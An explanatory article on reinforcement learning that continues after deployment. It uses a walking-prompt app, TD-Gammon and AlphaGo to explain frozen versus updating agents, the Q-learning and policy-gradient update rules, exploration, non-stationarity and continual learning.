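# Reinforcement learning during operation, and weapons that keep learning in the field

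## Reinforcement learning and the usual split between training and use

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to get higher scores later. Researchers have used it for board games, robots, advertising, health apps and language models. Engineers usually train the program, test it, and then release a copy that no longer changes. Some systems keep learning while people use them, so the program in use is not quite the one that passed the tests. That difference hardly matters in a game, but it matters a good deal in a medical device or a weapon, because people allowed its use on the basis of those tests.

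### The basic terms

A phone app might decide, several times a day, whether to send its owner a prompt to get up and walk. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems of roughly this kind, some of which have reached clinical trials. The **agent** is the part of the software that makes the choice. Its **environment** is everything it acts on and receives signals from, including the owner, the phone's sensors, the weather and the working day. The agent has two **actions**, to send a prompt or to stay silent. Before each choice, it receives information such as the time, the owner's heart rate and the stress level the owner last reported. After each choice, it receives a **reward**, a number that scores the outcome. The designers might set the reward to the number of steps the owner takes in the next half hour.

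A **policy** is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The app's policy might give a prompt a 70% chance at noon on a calm day and a 5% chance in the middle of a meeting. Those probabilities depend on the agent's **parameters**, the stored numbers that learning changes. In a small app, the parameters could be a few dozen coefficients. In a neural network, they are the weights, which set the strengths of the connections between units and may number in the billions. An agent with one particular set of parameter values is a **version** of that agent.

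Training aims at the total reward over time, which researchers call the **return**, and not at the next reward alone. In the app the two can pull apart. A prompt every hour may well add steps today, but by Friday the owner has deleted the app, a danger Gazi and colleagues point out for systems like this, and after that there is no reward to collect. A common way to write the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

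where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. As a rule of thumb the sum reaches about 1/(1 − γ) decisions ahead: ten decisions if γ is 0.9, a hundred if γ is 0.99. If the app makes five decisions a day and its designers choose 0.9, the loss of the owner next month counts for practically nothing in the sum. So the designers' choice of γ settles how much future the agent's training takes into account, before any learning has happened.

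A reward scores only the action the agent took. If the app never sends a prompt in the evening, it will never collect data on whether evening prompts work. A learning agent therefore sometimes has to try actions that do not currently look best. This is called **exploration**, and if the environment includes people, they are affected when those actions turn out badly.

None of this arises in supervised learning, where people supply examples with the right answer attached. To train the walking app that way, somebody would have to label thousands of situations "prompt" or "don't prompt", and it is not obvious who would know the right labels. The computer scientist Gerald Tesauro built backgammon programs both ways, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Neurogammon learned from a database of recorded expert games. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, and its only reward was the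 result of each game.

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reports that a self-playing network with no built-in backgammon strategy began with random moves, in games that could last thousands of turns, and played about as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 games. When Tesauro gave such networks the same hand-made descriptions of the board that Neurogammon had used, they played far better than it did. A program trained to copy experts also copies their mistakes. For about thirty years, experts had agreed on how to play certain opening rolls, but a TD-Gammon analysis published in 1992 favoured a different move. A few top players tried it with success, and the old play virtually vanished from tournaments.

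However, a score carries less information than a label. A backgammon game between people takes 50 or 60 moves, and a win at the end does not show which moves contributed to it.

### Train, test, freeze, release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual order of work "train-then-fix". Engineers train the policy in a simulator, by self-play, on stored records of human behaviour, or with some mixture of these. They then test it, freeze its parameters and move the agent into **deployment**, its real use outside development and testing. Behdin and colleagues find this pattern throughout the field's history, from board games to agents that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled experimental fusion reactors. They want the field to move away from it, but grant that it suited those cases because the environment was stable, engineers could simulate it well, or the deployment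 was too short for much to change.

TD-Gammon, an early example of this split, did not learn while it competed. Version 1.0 played 51 games against three strong humans in late 1991 and lost by 13 points overall. Version 2.0 lost by 7 points over 38 exhibition games in 1992. Version 2.1 played 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie and lost by a single point. Tesauro improved the program between matches; version 2.0, for example, had trained on far more games than version 1.0 and searched further ahead.

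AlphaGo, the Go program from the company DeepMind, followed the same order on a much larger scale. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers first trained a network on 30 million labelled positions from human games, until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. They copied its weights into a second network and improved that one by reinforcement learning, in games against its own earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This second network beat the first in more than 80% of their games. The researchers then trained a third network on 30 million self-play positions to estimate which side would win. In tests after this training, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

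In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Only Lee was learning during the match, because AlphaGo's weights were frozen. Irpan (2016), in notes posted after each game, wrote that Lee reportedly stayed up all night after the second game working out new strategies with other professionals. When Lee won the fourth game, a journalist asked whether DeepMind had switched to a weaker program and was told that it had used the same version as before. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, added that even thousands of Lee's games would barely have affected a system trained on millions. If that is right, DeepMind gave up almost nothing by freezing the weights.

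Freezing a system also means that earlier test results still describe it. DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo after its match with Fan Hui in October 2015, so the result of that match described an older version. Chris Maddison, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the team knew AlphaGo's strength in October from those games, but did not know how the improved program would measure up against a player of Lee Sedol's class. Internal tests gave them some confidence.

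### Four arrangements after release

Once an agent is in use, its developers can handle further learning in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides on an update | How often updates come | Is there a test between update and use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Nobody | Never | No updates to test; all testing comes before release |
| **Retrained** | People, often because performance has dropped | Now and then, typically months apart | Yes, normally much like the one before first release |
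| **Gated** | An automatic process proposes each update, and tests set by people accept or reject it | Frequently, for example every night | Yes, every time |
| **Ungated** | The learning rule inside the running agent | As often as after every outcome | No |

The walking app could run under any of these arrangements. A fixed app ships with one policy and applies it to every owner permanently. Under retraining, the company looks at a year of records, sees that people have begun to ignore the prompts, trains a new version and tests it before sending it out. In a gated arrangement, the company's servers train a new version each night on that day's prompts and steps, and it reaches phones only if it passes set checks, such as sending no prompts at three in the morning. An ungated app adjusts its parameters on the phone after each walk and each ignored prompt, and uses the result for its next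 decision.

A fixed agent is sometimes the right choice. Behdin and colleagues cite a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning could not improve its results.

**Learning in operation** means changing the parameters based on outcomes in real use. Gated and ungated agents do this by definition, and a retrained agent does it slowly if its new training data come from its own deployment. No sharp line on this scale separates training from use. A company that retrains once a year can move to once a month and then to once a night, and each step looks like a modest change of schedule. Behdin and colleagues describe a code-completion product whose full cycle of release, data collection and update takes one and a half to two hours. The test can also shrink gradually, from weeks of trials with people to an hour of automatic runs to a glance at one average.

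Behdin and colleagues draw their main contrast by who triggers an update. They treat both periodic retraining and uninterrupted learning as learning rules, but in the first, people outside the agent decide when to retrain, whereas a continual learner decides for itself when and how to update. This distinction is reasonable for judging how well the agent will perform. For anyone who has to vouch for the system, whether an update is tested before use seems to matter more than who triggers it. An agent that chooses when to update still runs a tested version if each new version has to wait for a test, whereas an engineer who installs an unchecked update by hand puts an untested version into use.

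One product can also sit at two points on the scale at once. In the process that Gazi and colleagues describe for health apps, the agent learns by itself during a deployment, and afterwards people analyse the data, revise the algorithm and deploy it again. Unless the designers add a check, such an app is ungated during each deployment and retrained between deployments. Analysts may still be working through the records up to some date while the running agent learns from later ones, so the agent they studied has already changed by the time their revision is ready.

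### Changes that leave the parameters alone

A system such as a chatbot can behave differently from one day to the next without any change to its parameters. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news publication Transformer, developers freeze a frontier model's parameters when they deploy it, and a user who tells the model that it did a good job does not alter them. The model's apparent memory is a separate database of notes from earlier chats. The model can take these notes into its context, the text it works from when it produces an answer. Some models have room there for about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 25 novels. The context also includes documents fetched by a web search and the prompt, a set of standing instructions that an operator can edit at any time. All of these change the model's input but not its policy, so given the same input,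 it would assign the same probabilities as on the day of the test.

AlphaGo also revised stored numbers during a game without changing the weights of its three networks. To choose a move, it built a tree of possible continuations and kept a visit count and an average value for each move in the tree. It updated these after every simulated line of play and used them to evaluate the position on the board.

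The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. An operator can restore the tested system by deleting the memory file or going back to the old prompt. After a parameter update, the operator needs a saved copy of the old parameters, because a neural network spreads what it has newly learned across the same weights that hold everything else.

An agent's behaviour can still change while its weights are frozen. A line in a memory file such as "this customer never wants refunds" can redirect an agent as thoroughly as a week of training could. Behdin and colleagues accept that one can, in principle, treat the context as part of the agent's changing internal state and count the whole as a kind of continual learning. They leave open whether an agent with a context of limited length can explore, or work out which past action led to which reward.

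Some designs fall in between. Transformer describes Titans, a Google architecture in which a small memory module updates its own weights during use whenever it encounters something unexpected, while the large core model stays frozen. Surprise, rather than reward, drives these updates, but they still change some of the parameters, so a test of the released version no longer covers the whole system.

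### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" appears often in this literature, with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that an agent learns by interacting with an environment rather than from a fixed set of records, or that it learns in real use rather than before release. An agent that does all its interacting inside a simulator is online in the first sense but offline in the second.

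The agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo is such a case. It learned through interaction, by driving in huge numbers of simulated races. Gazi and colleagues nevertheless write that its developers trained it "entirely offline in simulation", because they deployed it afterwards as a fixed controller. Tesauro's article uses "off-line" and "on-line" in three ways within a few paragraphs. It calls TD-Gammon's self-play "off-line training", says that a simulator can generate experience "on-line", and refers to the "on-line searches" of chess programs, which are calculations made during a game and involve no learning.

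Offline learning can also happen while a system is in use. A walking app whose servers train overnight on the day's stored records learns offline, in the sense that it works from a fixed batch of data. But those records all come from real use, and the owner has a different agent the next morning.

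## How one outcome changes the agent's parameters

After an agent takes an action and receives a reward, a formula turns the two into small changes in the agent's parameters, whether the agent learns overnight on a server or a second after each decision. The textbook Barto wrote with Richard Sutton traces the idea to a 1911 law of animal behaviour from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. A program can apply the law in two ways. In value learning, the agent estimates how much reward each action leads to and prefers actions with high estimates. In policy-gradient learning, it adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly.

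### Estimating what an action is worth

The best-known rule for value learning is **Q-learning**, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q, for each pairing of a situation with an action. Q estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes that action now and the best available actions from then on. The table entries are the agent's parameters, and each outcome changes one of them:

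new Q = Q + α [r + γ max Q′ − Q]

The Q on the right is the old estimate, and r is the reward the agent just received. Q′ stands for the entries for the agent's next situation, so max Q′ is the value of the best action there. The discount factor γ is the same as in the return. The **step size** α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

In this example, the walking app counts its reward in hundreds of steps, and its entry for sending a prompt at noon on a calm day is 2.0. The app sends one and the owner walks 100 steps, so r is 1. The best entry in the next situation is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1.

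Target: 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

Error: 3.7 − 2.0 = 1.7

New Q: 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17

The app moves only a tenth of the way to the target because a single outcome is weak evidence, since the owner may have had a bus to catch. With α at 0.1, the estimate is a weighted average in which the newest outcome counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, and the one before that for 8.1%. If the same outcome came ten times in a row, Q would reach about 3.11. A larger step size makes the agent learn faster but react more to flukes, and the best setting depends on how quickly the world changes.

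Agents commonly turn these estimates into choices by taking the action with the highest entry, except for an occasional random pick. Suppose the app picks at random in 10% of its decisions, and the entry for staying silent is 2.1. Before the update, silence had the higher entry, so the app sent a prompt at calm noons only 5% of the time. One walk of 100 steps raises the entry for prompting to 2.17, and the app then prompts 95% of the time. Sutton and Barto point out that, with this method, an arbitrarily small change in the estimates can shift the probabilities dramatically. Capping the size of each update therefore doesn't cap the change in behaviour.

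The target includes an estimate, the 3 for the next situation, which may be wrong. Researchers call learning one estimate from another **bootstrapping**. It lets an agent learn before the final result is known, but it also spreads errors. Taking the maximum makes these errors worse, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often too high by chance.

Sutton and Barto show the effect in a small task. A step to the right ends the task with a reward of 0, and a step to the left leads to a choice among many actions whose rewards all average −0.1. Going left is always a mistake, but Q-learning strongly favours it at first because a few of those actions happen to have given high rewards so far. One remedy is to keep two tables of action values, using one to pick the best action and the other to look up that action's value.

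Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values if the environment's probabilities stay the same and the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The step sizes must also shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. A step size of 1/n for the nth try meets this condition, but a constant 0.1 does not, so its estimates keep moving with the latest rewards. Sutton and Barto regard that as desirable in a changing environment, and write that practitioners seldom use the shrinking step sizes. An agent that learns in operation will therefore usually run without a guarantee of convergence.

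### Shifting the probabilities directly

A policy-gradient agent does not need a table of values. The classic algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its arithmetic is easiest to follow with one situation and two actions. Suppose the app always sends a prompt at noon and chooses between an encouraging wording and a plain reminder. The reward is 1 if the owner goes for a walk and 0 otherwise.

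Each wording has a preference, H, and the app chooses the first wording with probability e^H₁ / (e^H₁ + e^H₂). Only the difference between the two preferences matters, and equal preferences give each wording a probability of 0.5. After each trial, the rule in Sutton and Barto changes the preference of the wording that the app chose by

α (r − b) (1 − p)

where p is the probability that wording had, and b is the **baseline**, usually an average of past rewards. The other preference moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

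With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 0.4, a rewarded trial produces a change of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. The preference for the wording used rises by 0.1, the other preference falls by 0.1, and the probability of the wording used goes from 0.5 to about 0.55. If the owner stays put, r is 0, both changes reverse sign, and that probability drops to about 0.45.

In an agent with many parameters, the same rule takes the form

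new θ = θ + α (G − b) ∇ ln π(A | S, θ)

θ (theta) stands for the agent's parameters, G is the return that followed action A in situation S, and π(A | S, θ) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient, ∇, is a list with one number per parameter, showing how strongly a small increase in that parameter would raise the logarithm of the probability. The update moves each parameter in the direction that makes the action more likely if the return was above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it was below. The logarithm makes the step larger for actions with a low probability. Otherwise, actions the agent already takes often would be updated more often and could become favored for that reason alone.

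Learning suffers badly without the baseline. Suppose the two rewards were 5 and 4 instead of 1 and 0. With no baseline, the poor outcome of 4 would raise a wording's probability from 0.5 to 0.83 because 4 is positive, and the app would favor whichever wording it tried first. When Sutton and Barto tested the rule on ten-action problems with average rewards near 4, it performed much worse without the baseline.

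Under this rule the probabilities change smoothly, so a small enough step cannot reverse a policy in one update, whereas the step from 2.0 to 2.17 did in the app's table. This helps anyone who wants to limit how much an agent can change between two checks. But small steps add up. If b stays at 0.5, ten rewarded trials in a row with the same wording raise that wording's probability from 0.5 to about 0.79.

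### Actor and critic

An **actor-critic** method puts the two approaches together. The actor is a policy that learns by policy gradients. The critic is an estimate, V, of the return to expect from each situation. After every action the agent computes an error much like the one in Q-learning:

δ = r + γV′ − V

V is the estimate for the situation before the action, and V′ is the estimate for the situation after it. The critic and the actor both learn from δ (delta). With the earlier figures of V = 2.0, a reward of 1, V′ = 3 and γ = 0.9, δ is 1.7. With a step size of 0.1, the critic's estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.17. The actor uses δ in place of (r − b), and with a step size of 0.4, the probability of the action rises from 0.5 to about 0.66.

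REINFORCE needs the complete return, so it can update only after a game or session ends. An actor-critic agent can update after every step, which suits a system that runs indefinitely. But errors in the critic's estimates affect the actor's updates. If the next situation is really worth 1 and not 3, the correct δ was −0.1, and the action's probability should have fallen slightly instead of rising to 0.66.

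### One update, many situations

A table is practical only when there are few situations. Suppose the walking app distinguishes the 336 half-hours of the week, ten heart-rate bands and five stress levels. That makes 16,800 situations and, with two actions for each, 33,600 entries. At five decisions a day, the app would need more than 18 years to try each entry once.

Larger agents therefore compute their values or probabilities from features of the situation, using far fewer parameters than there are situations. For example, the app could estimate the value of prompting by adding a weight of 1.2 if the owner is calm and a weight of 0.8 if it is a weekday. Its estimate for a calm weekday is then 2.0. The same outcome as before gives a target of 3.7 and an error of 1.7, and the rule now adds 0.17 to both weights. The estimate for calm weekdays rises to 2.34. The estimate for calm Sundays also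 rises, from 1.2 to 1.37, although the app has no new data about Sundays.

A neural network does the same thing with thousands or billions of weights. Most of them contribute to its output in many situations, so an update after one outcome also changes the output in others. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo could hardly have played without this spread, since most positions in a new game are new to the program. The spread also makes the effects of an update hard to predict. In the small example, anyone can see that Sundays have changed, but with a large network the practical way to find out what has changed is to run it on other situations.

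With more situations than parameters, Sutton and Barto explain, making one estimate more accurate invariably makes others less accurate. They illustrate this with a random walk over 1,000 positions in a row, which ends with a reward of −1 at the left end and +1 at the right. The agent has only ten parameters for its estimates, one for each block of 100 positions. In the leftmost block it visits the innermost position more than three times as often as the outermost, so the shared estimate lies closer to the value of the former and is too high for the latter. An agent that learns in use will likewise tend to be most accurate where it spends most of its time, and those need not be the situations where a mistake costs most. (Long runs of updates can also erase earlier skills, which is a separate problem.)

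The convergence proof also no longer applies, because Watkins and Dayan restrict it to look-up tables. They note that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

### When the outcome comes late

In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions that may have produced it. Researchers still call this the **credit assignment** problem.

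REINFORCE gives every action the return that followed it. When a backgammon program wins, all its moves become more likely, including the blunders. Over many games the blunders turn up more often in losses than in wins, so the updates are right on average, but this can take a very large number of games. The method is still used at the largest scale. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, describes an agent that may call hundreds of tools on one programming task and summarize its own work along the way. In training, the final reward applies to every token the agent produced during the task, including the summaries. If an attempt fails, a summary that dropped a vital fact becomes less likely, but so does every sensible step before it. The training samples several attempts at each problem, which gives a fairer comparison than a single attempt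 would.

Bootstrapping methods pass the credit backwards instead. Sutton and Barto use the example of a walk over five positions, A to E, each with a starting estimate of 0.5. Suppose the first walk goes from C through D and E and off the right end, where the reward is 1. A one-step method changes only E's estimate, which rises to 0.55 with a step size of 0.1. If the next walk passes from D to E, D's target is 0.55, and its estimate rises to 0.505. The reward's effect moves back one position per visit. A three-step method, which adds up three rewards before it uses an estimate, would have raised C, D and E after the first walk. In a similar test with 19 positions, methods that used an intermediate number of steps had the smallest errors.

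These methods credit actions that came before an outcome, without establishing that the actions caused it. They rely on averaging over many outcomes to cancel out coincidences. If the owner was about to walk the dog anyway, the prompt still gets the credit. With a longer delay, more unrelated events occur between the action and the outcome, so the agent needs more outcomes to average out their effects.

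### Why an agent has to explore

A reward scores only the action taken, so the table entry for an action the agent avoids never changes. Suppose evening prompts are really worth 3, but the owner had flu when the first one arrived, and the entry for prompting fell to 0.5. The entry for silence is 1.0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry will stay silent every evening from then on, and no later outcome can correct the 0.5. Without exploration, an entry that is too low can stay wrong permanently, while one that is too high tends to be corrected, because the app sends prompts, gets poor results and lowers the entry.

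This happens often even in simple problems. Sutton and Barto generated 2,000 tasks with ten actions each and noisy rewards, and ran agents on them for 1,000 steps. The agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated reward found the best action in only about a third of the tasks. In the others, its first tries of the best action gave low rewards, and it never returned to that action. Its reward averaged about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55.

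The usual remedy for value learners is **epsilon-greedy** choice. The agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. In the same tests, an agent with ε at 0.1 usually found the best action fairly early but could never choose it more than 91% of the time, because it kept making random picks. An agent with ε at 0.01 improved more slowly but would eventually have performed better.

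Another trick is to start all the estimates far too high. Every action then yields less than its estimate, so the agent tries them all. This produces exploration only at the beginning. If an action becomes good a year later, nothing in this method makes the agent try it again.

Policy-gradient agents explore by sampling each action according to its probability, so they still choose an action with a probability of 0.05 about once in twenty decisions. They explore less in this way as they learn. Once one of the two wordings has reached a probability of 0.95, a failure lowers it only to 0.949. A success with the other wording raises that wording's probability more, from 0.05 to about 0.07, but the agent now rarely tries it. The policy can still recover from a mistake, but only slowly, and more slowly the closer the probability gets to 1.

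### Which version produced the data

Because of the "max", Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best action next, even when the agent then explores. A related rule, Sarsa, uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the app makes a random choice after its noon prompt, and the entry for that choice is only 1. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is below the old estimate of 2.0, so the prompt's entry falls to 1.99. Q-learning raised it to 2.17 from the same experience.

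Sarsa is an **on-policy** method because it evaluates the policy that produces the data, including that policy's random choices. Q-learning is **off-policy** because it learns about a policy that always takes the best action, using data produced by a different policy. Singh and colleagues note that off-policy methods, unlike on-policy ones, can at least in concept separate exploration from control.

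Sutton and Barto compared Q-learning and Sarsa in a grid world with a cliff. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a fall gave −100 and sent the agent back to the start. Both agents chose a random action 10% of the time (ε = 0.1). Q-learning learned the shortest route, along the cliff edge, and occasionally fell off when a random action sent it the wrong way. Sarsa learned a longer route further from the edge and collected more reward during learning. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up on the shortest route. For a system that keeps exploring while people use it, Sarsa's route is arguably better because it allows for the agent's random actions.

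Off-policy learning lets the agent use old data. In **experience replay**, the agent stores each situation, action, reward and next situation, and runs the update on these records many times. Watkins and Dayan already described how such reuse biases the agent towards the particular sample of outcomes it has met. In the limit, the agent works out the best actions for its records rather than for the actual environment. Combining bootstrapping, a neural network and off-policy data can also make the estimates grow without bound.

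Old records are less useful for policy-gradient methods, whose formula averages over the situations and actions that the current policy produces. Suppose the app tries each of the two wordings 50 times, and then an update changes their probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. In 100 trials, the new version would use the wordings about 55 and 45 times, so the old records no longer have the right proportions.

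A developer can correct for this by weighting each record by the new probability divided by the old one, which here is 1.1 or 0.9. The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so after 20 decisions their product ranges from about 0.12 to 6.7, and a few heavily weighted sequences can dominate the average. Weighting cannot help with an action that the old version never took.

The practical solution is to collect fresh data after each update. Behdin and colleagues explain that the code-completion product has a short release cycle because earlier user data go stale once the parameters change, so the company has to deploy a new version to collect more. The learning method thus sets the pace of releases, which limits the time for testing each version.

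When Cursor trains Composer 2 in simulated sessions, it keeps the training data up to date by replacing the agent's weights partway through an attempt, so later steps come from a newer version than earlier ones. If a deployed agent were updated this way, an investigator might find that several versions had handled a single task.

### Why training has no built-in end

Sutton and Barto write out REINFORCE and the actor-critic method as short programs, and the main loop in both begins with "Loop forever". The formulas are the same in practice runs and in real use, whether the reward r comes from a simulator or from a person with a phone.

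Learning also doesn't stop by itself once the estimates are right. Suppose an entry has reached its correct average of 3.7, and the next outcome gives a target of 2.7. With a step size of 0.1, the entry drops to 3.6. If the step size shrinks as 1/n, the thousandth outcome still moves the entry by a thousandth of the error. Behdin and colleagues partly attribute the habit of stopping learning to the field's standard mathematics, which defines a best policy for an unchanging environment and so suggests that people can finish the learning and then deploy the result indefinitely.

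Training ends when someone stops applying the updates or sets α to zero, which leaves Q unchanged whatever the reward. Exploration is controlled separately, by ε. A frozen app that picks at random in 10% of its decisions will keep doing so, without learning from the results, until someone sets ε to zero as well.

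## Why a fixed agent loses performance, and when continued learning helps

Setting the step size to zero does not reduce performance if the agent already has the best possible policy and the world stays as it was in training. Behdin and colleagues argue that few agents in real use meet both conditions. Typically the agent cannot reach the best policy, either because its parameters cannot express it or because finding it would take more time, data or computing power than anyone has. Many such agents still receive a reward after release, a combination that Behdin and colleagues call **measurable deployment**. They conclude that an agent in this situation should never stop learning.

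An agent that falls short of the best policy has room to improve, but this does not guarantee that continued learning will help. Its next update may make it worse, because rewards are noisy and an update after one outcome also affects its behavior in other situations. Whether continued learning helps depends on how fast the environment changes and how good the reward signal is.

### Four sources of change

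**Non-stationarity** is change over time in the environment, the goals or the situations an agent meets. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies it by its scope and by what drives it. Behdin and colleagues give a more practical list of four sources, and continued learning helps with some more than others.

An agent's own actions can change its environment. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like, so its old data no longer quite match their tastes. Continued learning helps the system keep up, although every update also changes those tastes again.

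The environment also changes for reasons outside the agent's control, such as the seasons, new regulations or ageing hardware. Behdin and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that repeats one task. The task itself stays the same, but the arm's accuracy drifts as its joints wear. Such wear is probably the best case for continued learning, because the change is gradual and each movement gives new evidence of it. Regular cycles are a weaker case, because a fixed policy can account for them. For example, a walking app that receives the month as an input can treat January and July differently.

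Goals change too. The company behind the app may decide, for example, that undisturbed sleep matters as much as steps. Continued learning then helps only if someone rewrites the reward, because otherwise the agent keeps getting better at the old goal.

Finally, an agent can meet situations that its training never contained, as a ride-hailing agent might on the night of a huge concert. The hardest of these are "black swans", rare events with very bad outcomes that an agent may treat as impossible. Learning from experience is a poor defence against them because the agent has to go through one before it can learn from it. With a step size of 0.1, the first such event moves the agent's estimate only a tenth of the way toward the observed outcome.

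### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues tested gradual wear in a small simulation, the Rusting Pendulum. The agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there by choosing how hard to turn it. It observes the rod's position and speed of rotation. The reward has a maximum of zero and is higher the more upright and still the rod is. The researchers added friction at the hinge that grows roughly with the square of time, with some random noise. The agent does not observe the friction directly.

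The learning agent used a version of Sarsa with a constant step size of 0.1 and chose among seven torques. Each run lasted 250,000 steps without a reset. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied the current policy and ran the copy without updates. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

They also tested the agent on an ordinary pendulum. Once it had learned enough, its frozen copies did as well as the learner, so freezing did no harm in itself. On the rusting pendulum, the frozen copies' performance fell because they had never learned the larger torques that a stiffer joint requires, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance.

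The set-up suits the learner, though, because the friction rises gradually and the learner gets an accurate reward after every step. Behdin and colleagues also note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap on a given problem.

A robot trained in simulation can face a similar problem when it is first deployed. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely, camera images differ from rendered ones, and real sensors and motors have delays that the simulator lacks. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the **sim-to-real gap**. They often vary the simulator's settings at random during training so that the policy tolerates a range of conditions. Better methods have also cut the data needed for one grasping task from 580,000 real-world samples to 5,000. Behdin and colleagues object that these approaches still rely on engineers being able to close the gap before training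 ends.

That objection is only partly convincing. If the simulated arm is 5% too light, the error is the same every day, so an agent that learned on the real robot for a while and was then frozen would handle it. Learning needs to continue indefinitely only for errors that keep changing, such as those caused by wear.

### What it costs to follow a change

Suppose the walking app's evening prompt leads to a walk in 80 of 100 trials, and then the owner changes jobs and the success rate drops to 20%. At the time of the change, the app's estimate of that rate is 80%.

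If an action succeeds in 80 of its first 100 trials and its success rate then drops to 0.2, a running average of all trials takes another 100 trials to fall to 0.5, when the record shows 80 + 20 successes in 200 trials. With a constant step size of 0.1, the gap between the estimate and the new rate starts at 0.6 and shrinks on average by a tenth per trial. The estimate reaches 0.5 when 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ = 0.3, after about seven trials. If the good period had lasted 1,000 trials, the running average would need 1,000 more, while the constant step size would still need about seven.

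The price is permanent noise. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, gives a formula for the long-run error of a constant step size when the target stays put. For independent trials with a success rate p, it becomes

standard deviation = √[α / (2 − α) × p(1 − p)]

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.8, this is √(0.1/1.9 × 0.16), or about 0.09. Other step sizes give a different bargain:

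| Rule | Average trials until the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | Long-run standard deviation if the rate stays at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Running average | 100, and more the longer it has run | Shrinks towards 0 (0.04 after 100 trials) |
| Step size 0.01 | 69 | 0.03 |
| Step size 0.1 | 7 | 0.09 |
| Step size 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 |

An error of 0.09 matters when two actions have similar success rates. If an alternative works 70% of the time, its success rate is only about one standard deviation away, so the app will occasionally switch to the worse action even though nothing has changed. The noise is larger if bad luck comes in streaks, for instance because the owner has flu for a week. With a correlation of 0.5 between one trial's error and the next, Khodadadian's formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.15.

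Khodadadian also derives a good step size for a target that keeps drifting. In this example it is the cube root of 2d²/0.16, where d is the typical change in the success rate per trial and 0.16 is the variance of a single outcome. A drift of one percentage point per trial gives a step size of about 0.11, and a drift of 0.1 percentage points gives about 0.02. A step size of 0.1 therefore suits a success rate that changes quite fast. Developers usually don't know the drift or the noise before release, and an agent with the wrong step size can do worse than one that has stopped learning.

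### Which agents never stop

Behdin and colleagues base much of their case on a definition from Abel, Precup and colleagues' *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Under this definition, a problem is one of **continual reinforcement learning** if the best agents never stop learning.

To make "never stop" precise, Abel and colleagues choose a set of policies, which they call a basis. It might contain every policy that a particular neural network can express, one for each setting of its weights. As an agent gains experience, it switches from one policy in the basis to another, and it either settles on one eventually or keeps switching forever. The problem is continual if all the best agents keep switching forever.

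Abel and colleagues illustrate the benefit of continued learning with an environment that contains ten grid worlds. At each step, the active world has a 0.1% chance of changing, and the agent cannot see which one it is in. Over 250 runs, a Q-learning agent with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more on average than one whose step size shrank to zero. Abel and colleagues call the conclusion unsurprising, since any policy that suits one world fails in the next.

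Whether a problem is continual depends on the choice of basis. If the walking app's basis contains only policies that use the time of day, the best agent has to change policy every winter and every spring, so the problem is continual. If the basis also contains policies that use the date, one of them may work all year. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what designers can build. That seems right, but it means nobody can tell from the environment alone whether an agent needs to keep learning.

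In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the **big world hypothesis**, that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". This is a reason to think that the available policies will usually be too limited. Such an agent cannot store a good response to everything, so it does better to adapt to the part of the world it is in now and forget some of the rest.

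*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) uses a model of a decision-maker with limited memory to describe when building larger agents avoids this problem. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the environment, the loss from limited memory goes to zero. If memory grows at the same rate or more slowly, the decision-maker ends up ignoring almost all possible states of the world, whatever rule it uses to update.

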